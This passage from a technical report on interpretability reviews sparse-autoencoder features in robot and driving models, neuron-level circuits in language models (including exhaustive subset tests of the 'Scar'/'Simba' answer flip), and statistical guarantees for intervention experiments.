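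The comparison somewhat favours features. There are four times as many features as raw units, so more of them have a chance to pass. The rule also sets the threshold for firing at no more than 30% of a unit's maximum activation. This suits features, which are usually off, but a raw unit that is nearly always active might need a higher threshold to show a clear meaning. Still, these differences probably don't explain why no raw units passed in OpenVLA.

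Evidence from models that don't control robots points to the same conclusion. Using a benchmark derived from a large study of human judgments, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that autoencoders made individual units respond more consistently to one thing.

Raw units may still be good enough for steering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* describes changing the behavior of OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, through their internal activations, both in simulation and on a physical robot. Ahmed and colleagues did not clamp neurons in their experiments, so their results show that features are easier to name but not that they are better places to intervene.

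### Connecting features to a driving model's scores

PilotNet outputs one steering number, but the driving model GTRS scores many possible paths and picks the best. GTRS has separate outputs for progress, collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other requirements. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained an autoencoder on the 256 activations that describe each path just before scoring. They then looked for the features that influence each output.

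Their first step, attribution, quickly estimates the influence of every feature on an output f:

attribution = (∂f/∂zᵢ) · (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation, z̄ᵢ is its average over the dataset, and ∂f/∂zᵢ is how steeply the output changes with the feature. For the top candidates, they then patched each feature to its average and measured the actual change:

effect = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to z̄ᵢ)|

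The second step is necessary because a slope can give a poor estimate of a feature's effect. Suppose the output is tanh(zᵢ), the average activation is 0 and the current activation is 3. The curve is almost flat at 3, so attribution gives about 0.03, but patching in the average changes the output by 0.995. A feature like this could rank too low on attribution to be patched, so the procedure can miss important features.

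Motzkus and Bernhard next discard weak effects and measure how specific each feature is to one output. With H outputs, sorted from least to most affected, let Cₖ be the share of the feature's total influence that goes to the first k:

specificity = 1 − (2/(H − 1)) · (C₁ + … + C_{H−1})

A feature's specificity is 1 if it influences only one output and 0 if it influences all of them equally. If its influence on four outputs is split 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, its specificity is 1 − (2/3) · (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4), or 0.53.

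Several features were most active when there was a car ahead. They influenced all the outputs, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model learned a correlation, because a car stopped ahead often means there is a traffic light. For paths that would hit the car, the same features influenced the collision scores much more, as expected if they represent a car ahead. Adding or removing a car in the image would test this interpretation more directly.

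They also zeroed three features that seemed harmful. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the model's overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, and zeroing the features raised it to 0.593. The score for staying on the road rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while the progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The edited model's paths were slower and more cautious.

This is an improvement on the benchmark, but it explains little about the three features. Motzkus and Bernhard chose them for their influence and did not say what they represent. They also did not report the effect of removing three other influential features, and any edit that favoured slower paths might have improved some of the same scores. The benchmark, NAVSIM, evaluates planned paths in recorded scenes, so the test does not show how the edited model would handle situations created by its own driving.

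### How far the features depend on the autoencoder

Different autoencoders can produce different features. When Motzkus and Bernhard used 256 features, individual features closely followed the car's speed, acceleration and route command, with an average best correlation of 0.85. With 1,024 features, of which 128 could be active at once, the correlation fell to 0.76, but the model drove better with that autoencoder inserted (0.552 against 0.497). The larger autoencoder kept more of the information the model uses but spread speed and similar quantities over more features. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the smaller one, which is sensible for interpretation, but the features therefore partly reflect what they wanted to find.

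Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on OpenVLA from different random starts. The two shared 81–83% of their named features, and 73% had the same name in both. The named features are therefore not just accidents of one training run, but this doesn't show that they would reappear in an autoencoder of a different size or design.

Reconstruction also loses information, and the usual measure of accuracy can understate how much this matters. At one OpenVLA layer, an autoencoder explained 99.8% of the variation in the activations, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, success fell from 68.0% to 0.2%. They think small errors cause OpenVLA to output the wrong one of 256 possible action values, and these mistakes build up as the robot moves. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, succeeded at least 95% of the time in the same test.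 But when Grant and colleagues averaged its action tokens before reconstructing them, success fell from 81% to 3%.

*RAVEL* (2024), which evaluates interpretability methods on language models, notes that researchers can translate activations into features and back exactly only if the reconstruction error is zero. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem in their lesions by adding only the change in the reconstruction to the original activations:

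new h = h + reconstruction after the edit − reconstruction before the edit

If the researcher edits nothing, the policy behaves normally, because whatever the autoencoder missed is left in place. This is a good answer to the objection that lesions merely measure reconstruction errors. However, what the autoencoder missed may contain the same information as the zeroed feature, so a lesion with no effect is still ambiguous.

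### Labels from examples and side effects of clamping

Researchers still label many features by looking at the examples that activate them most. Motzkus and Bernhard named their features largely this way, and Swann and colleagues used hand labels to train their classifier. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares VLAs with models that also predict future images, trains its feature classifier on a sample that people checked by hand. Top examples can be misleading because they show a feature only at its strongest, and it may activate more weakly in quite different situations.

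Ahmed and colleagues remove some of this judgment by naming features with a fixed rule and testing the names on episodes that weren't used to choose them. The rule can still produce a wrong name when two things always occur together. If the gripper closes only when the arm is low, a feature that responds to the arm's height could be named "gripper closes next", and that name would still fit every new episode. To separate the two, researchers would have to set up scenes in which the arm is low but has nothing to grasp.

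Clamping can also disrupt the rest of the robot's behaviour. The clamp that made π0.5 move in the positive x direction at every step, contrary to the feature's label, also made it fail every attempt. Milder edits can avoid some of this disruption. Jin and colleagues multiplied the activations of features in the action expert by 1.5 instead of clamping them. In two tasks, the robot then lifted a bowl 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres higher on average. It still succeeded in all 30 attempts at the first task and all 20 at the second, so the success rate alone would not have shown the change.

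One of the two features came from the random sample, not the ranking, so the researchers found a useful feature without relying on its link to events. They tried only six features in each task and picked the ones that worked, so it is unclear how often a mild edit changes only one thing. When they weakened features instead, the success rate fell from normal to almost zero over a narrow range of edit strengths. On the physical robot, they limited the strengths they tried because a badly chosen edit could cause large movements and endanger people nearby.

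## A group of neurons that changes a language model's answer

This report includes a language model, which answers questions rather than controlling a body or a game, because one researcher tested groups of its neurons more exhaustively than anyone tested a group in the controllers described above. The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. A higher score makes a token more probable.

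In 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, gave the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B a riddle about the setting of *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", the film's villain. When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the hero. They found the group with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly neurons influence one another and the answer for a particular input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that "Scar" had a probability of 0.24 without the group, and 0.91 when the researchers instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

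The comparison with random neurons makes it unlikely that losing just any 18 neurons would have changed the answer. It doesn't show whether all 18 mattered, whether a different group would have had the same effect, or what information the group carries. Goodfire's public account leaves out how the researchers chose the size of the group and what they replaced its activations with.

### The case for reading neurons directly

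Goodfire used the example to support a broader argument, made by Cammarata in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. Some neurons in early image networks responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained this by superposition, the overlapping of features described in the previous section, which led many of them to study sparse autoencoders instead of the networks themselves.

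Cammarata helped find the standard example of superposition, in which an image network seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. The essay also describes a new version of the same network, with a better architecture but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

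Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures come from a neuron's history. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This plausibly explains how different inputs come to share a neuron, but it also makes it easy to find a connection afterwards and count a mixture as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

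Predictions are a better test. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and gave them to a judge model. From a description alone, the judge could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy. A description that mentions only Colorado could pass even if the neuron also fires for neighbouring states, because random text rarely mentions any of them.

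Tigges and colleagues also zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the parts they tested, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the increase in error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token was about twenty times higher in the largest. A person may therefore have more neurons to read in a larger model, even if each one is readable.

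In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small groups of neurons that account for a behaviour. In one test, the model Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, for example "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They scored the model by how strongly it preferred the right form, and judged each group, or circuit, by two measures:

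faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with all neurons averaged) / (intact score − score with all neurons averaged)

completeness = (score with only the circuit averaged − score with all neurons averaged) / (intact score − score with all neurons averaged)

"Averaged" refers to mean ablation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it scores the same alone as the intact model does, and a completeness of 0, because the model without it scores the same as the fully averaged model. If the intact model scores 4, the fully averaged model scores 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95.

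About 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features, partly because they used the output of each layer, where every number mixes many neurons. Circuits made from individual neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from those outputs. With a more accurate way of estimating influence, neuron circuits were as small as circuits made from features.

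Arora and colleagues also studied a task in which the model has to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded single steps, such as city to state, and steering them changed the answer. Other sets of neurons may work the same way.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz asked how much of such a group is needed to change the answer. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all, while the 18 in Goodfire's group have 262,144. Qwen3-32B did not fit in the available memory, so Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons and instead chose new groups in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. All the interventions changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

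The experiments measured the model's preference for the correct answer over one alternative:

margin = score of the correct answer − score of the alternative

effect = (margin before − margin after) / margin before

An effect of 1 means a tie, and an effect above 1, which Yavuz calls a flip, means the model now ranks the alternative higher. Each group consisted of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so that it could include neurons that have little effect alone.

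### Neurons that matter but hardly vary

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and had nearly the same effects on rephrased questions as on the originals. Most researchers would probably have accepted this as evidence that the neurons help the model retrieve capitals.

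Yavuz then replaced the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter.

The recorded activations explain the contrast between zeroing and swapping. Their typical size was 2.53, but a neuron's activation on one question typically differed by only 0.12 from its average on the others. Zeroing therefore changes a typical neuron about twenty times as much as a swap does. If the effect on the margin is proportional to the change in activation, a swap would change the margin by little more than 1%, and some of the neurons' changes would cancel out. The model relies on these neurons, but their activations are nearly the same whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm.

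The selection method made this outcome more likely. To estimate the effect of zeroing a neuron, Yavuz multiplied its activation by how steeply the margin changes with it, which favours neurons with large activations even if those activations never vary. The same neuron in layer 14 also had the strongest effect on all twenty questions, which would be odd for a neuron that held a particular capital.

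The neurons might still carry information that the swaps couldn't reveal, because all the questions were about capitals and had the same format. They might indicate the topic or signal to later layers that the answer should be a letter. Swapping in activations from an arithmetic question, or from a capital question without lettered options, would help test these possibilities.

### From Scar to Simba

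In the second study, the alternative answer was part of the question's content. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, the "bridge", and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz kept only the questions for which the model got both facts and the final answer right, with a margin of at least 1.

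Yavuz then copied activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the model's run on the full question. For each chain, the group contained neurons whose copied activations strongly affected the answer.

| Model | Chains tested | Group flips the answer | Text begins with the bridge | Fewest neurons needed, by chain | Chains with disjoint flipping subsets |
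|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1–6 (median 4) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1–8 (median 2) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 8 | 1–7 (median 2) | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. Disjoint subsets share no neurons. The last column counts only the chains whose answer the full group flipped. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B.

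Overwriting either disjoint subset was enough to lose the correct answer, whereas in the first section's max circuit, a researcher could remove either redundant unit without changing the output, because the other one took over. The effects of the language model's neurons roughly added up, although subsets usually had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects.

If the neurons' effects add up, whether two groups with no neurons in common can each change the answer depends partly on how confident the model is. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so there are two separate groups of five that work. If the margin is 5, it takes eleven, and any two groups of eleven share at least ten neurons. A group therefore looks replaceable at the smaller margin and unique at the larger one, even though each neuron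 has the same effect in both cases.

Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the observation exploratory.

The copied activations also did more than insert the bridge. When Yavuz filled the same neurons with activations from the full question of another chain, the median effect was 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 1.52 to 1.89 for activations from the matching simpler question. Roughly half of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the original answer. The groups were still somewhat specific to their own chains, since the same kind of patch had a median effect of only 0.09 to 0.18 on other chains.

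Disruption could also help explain Goodfire's result. The small models got nearly all the single facts right but combined them correctly in only about half of the chains, and their typical mistake was to answer with the bridge. A damaged model might therefore answer "Simba" just because it failed at the second step. When Yavuz zeroed a group chosen for that purpose, the correct answer's score fell by a median of 5.4 and the bridge's rose by 2.7. Patching lowered the answer's score less, by 3.7, and raised the bridge's more, by 4.1. The same two scores for Goodfire's group would show whether removing it raised the score for "Simba" or mainly lowered the score for "Scar".

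Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale. The subsets come from 12 neurons chosen mostly for their individual strength, so the search may have missed neurons that work only in combination. Each question had only one random control group. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margins and did not check that each one changes the generated text. The generated text can also be ambiguous. The patched Qwen model answered a question about the country of the city where the Beatles formed with "Liverpool, England", which begins with the bridge but also contains the right answer.

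### Several explanations for one network

Finding every subset that works does not settle which explanation is correct. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz's summary, they found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Sun and Toneva conclude that neither of the two usual approaches is guaranteed to lead to a single answer, whether researchers start from an algorithm and look for it in the network or start from a circuit and work out its algorithm.

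For example, a group of neurons that changes "Scar" to "Simba" might store the fact that Scar killed Simba's father, or might signal that the question requires a second step. Either way, patching from the simpler question would change the answer. The two explanations predict different results for a question such as "Who is the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which also requires a second step but doesn't involve Scar. If the neurons signal the second step, patching them should disrupt this answer too.

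A method can also produce an explanation of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

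### Statistical guarantees for interventions

In July 2026, Asiaee proposed a way to report that uncertainty. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, then gives each test a score from 0 to 1. If the researcher draws *n* tests at random and fixes *n* in advance, the true average lies within this distance of the measured one, except with probability δ:

distance = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

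With δ = 0.05, a distance of 0.05 requires 738 tests. The formula does not hold if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, so Asiaee adds wider intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. In the simplest version, the distance after 738 tests is about 0.11. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the scores vary required 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest one.

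Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, provided they correct for the oversampling afterwards. If they test one kind of intervention twice as often as the stated claim implies, they give each of its results half the weight.

Asiaee notes that an exact binomial interval also works for yes-or-no outcomes. For ten flips in eleven chains, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. This interval applies only if the eleven chains are a random sample from some larger set of questions, but Yavuz wrote them by hand. Even a narrow interval can't show what neurons represent. Zeroing the neurons on a million capital questions would have made the 27% more precise, but only swapping in other values would have shown how little the neurons vary.

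### Applying the tests to controllers

Comparing zeroing with swapping is as useful in a robot as in a language model. In the robot model π0.5, zeroing a single feature that was always active could stop the robot from completing its tasks. If researchers instead replaced the feature's value with one from another task and the robot still succeeded, the feature would probably be a constant that the rest of the network depends on. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new value might simply disrupt the movement.

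Exhaustive subset tests would suit the maze network's eleven cheese-tracking channels, which have only 2,048 subsets. Testing every subset on one decision in each of 200 mazes would take 409,600 partial runs of the network. Researchers could swap in activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere and from mazes with the cheese in the same place, and measure how many channels it takes to redirect the mouse. They should also report how strongly the mouse preferred its original move, because small subsets would look powerful if the mouse was nearly undecided.

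A steering command has no obvious point at which it flips. Researchers would have to choose a threshold, such as a change of five degrees, and the choice could determine whether a group looks unique. They would do better to report the size of the change for every subset.

The closed loop, in which each command affects the images that follow, is a larger difference. Yavuz changed the activations at one position and mainly measured the preference for the next token. Subset tests on recorded images would similarly show which neurons can change a car's next command, but not which ones change its route. Asiaee's guarantees also assume independently drawn inputs, and successive images from one drive are similar, so a thousand images from one bend don't count as a thousand independent tests.

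It is less clear that the case for readable neurons applies to controllers, because Goodfire's evidence comes from image networks and large language models. Tigges and colleagues could zero most activations in the parts of the language model they tested without much harm, but in all four families of comparable models that inneratom-ai tested, smaller models needed a larger share of their neurons. A lane-keeping network with 19 neurons may need most of them at every moment, and each may contribute to several parts of the steering command.
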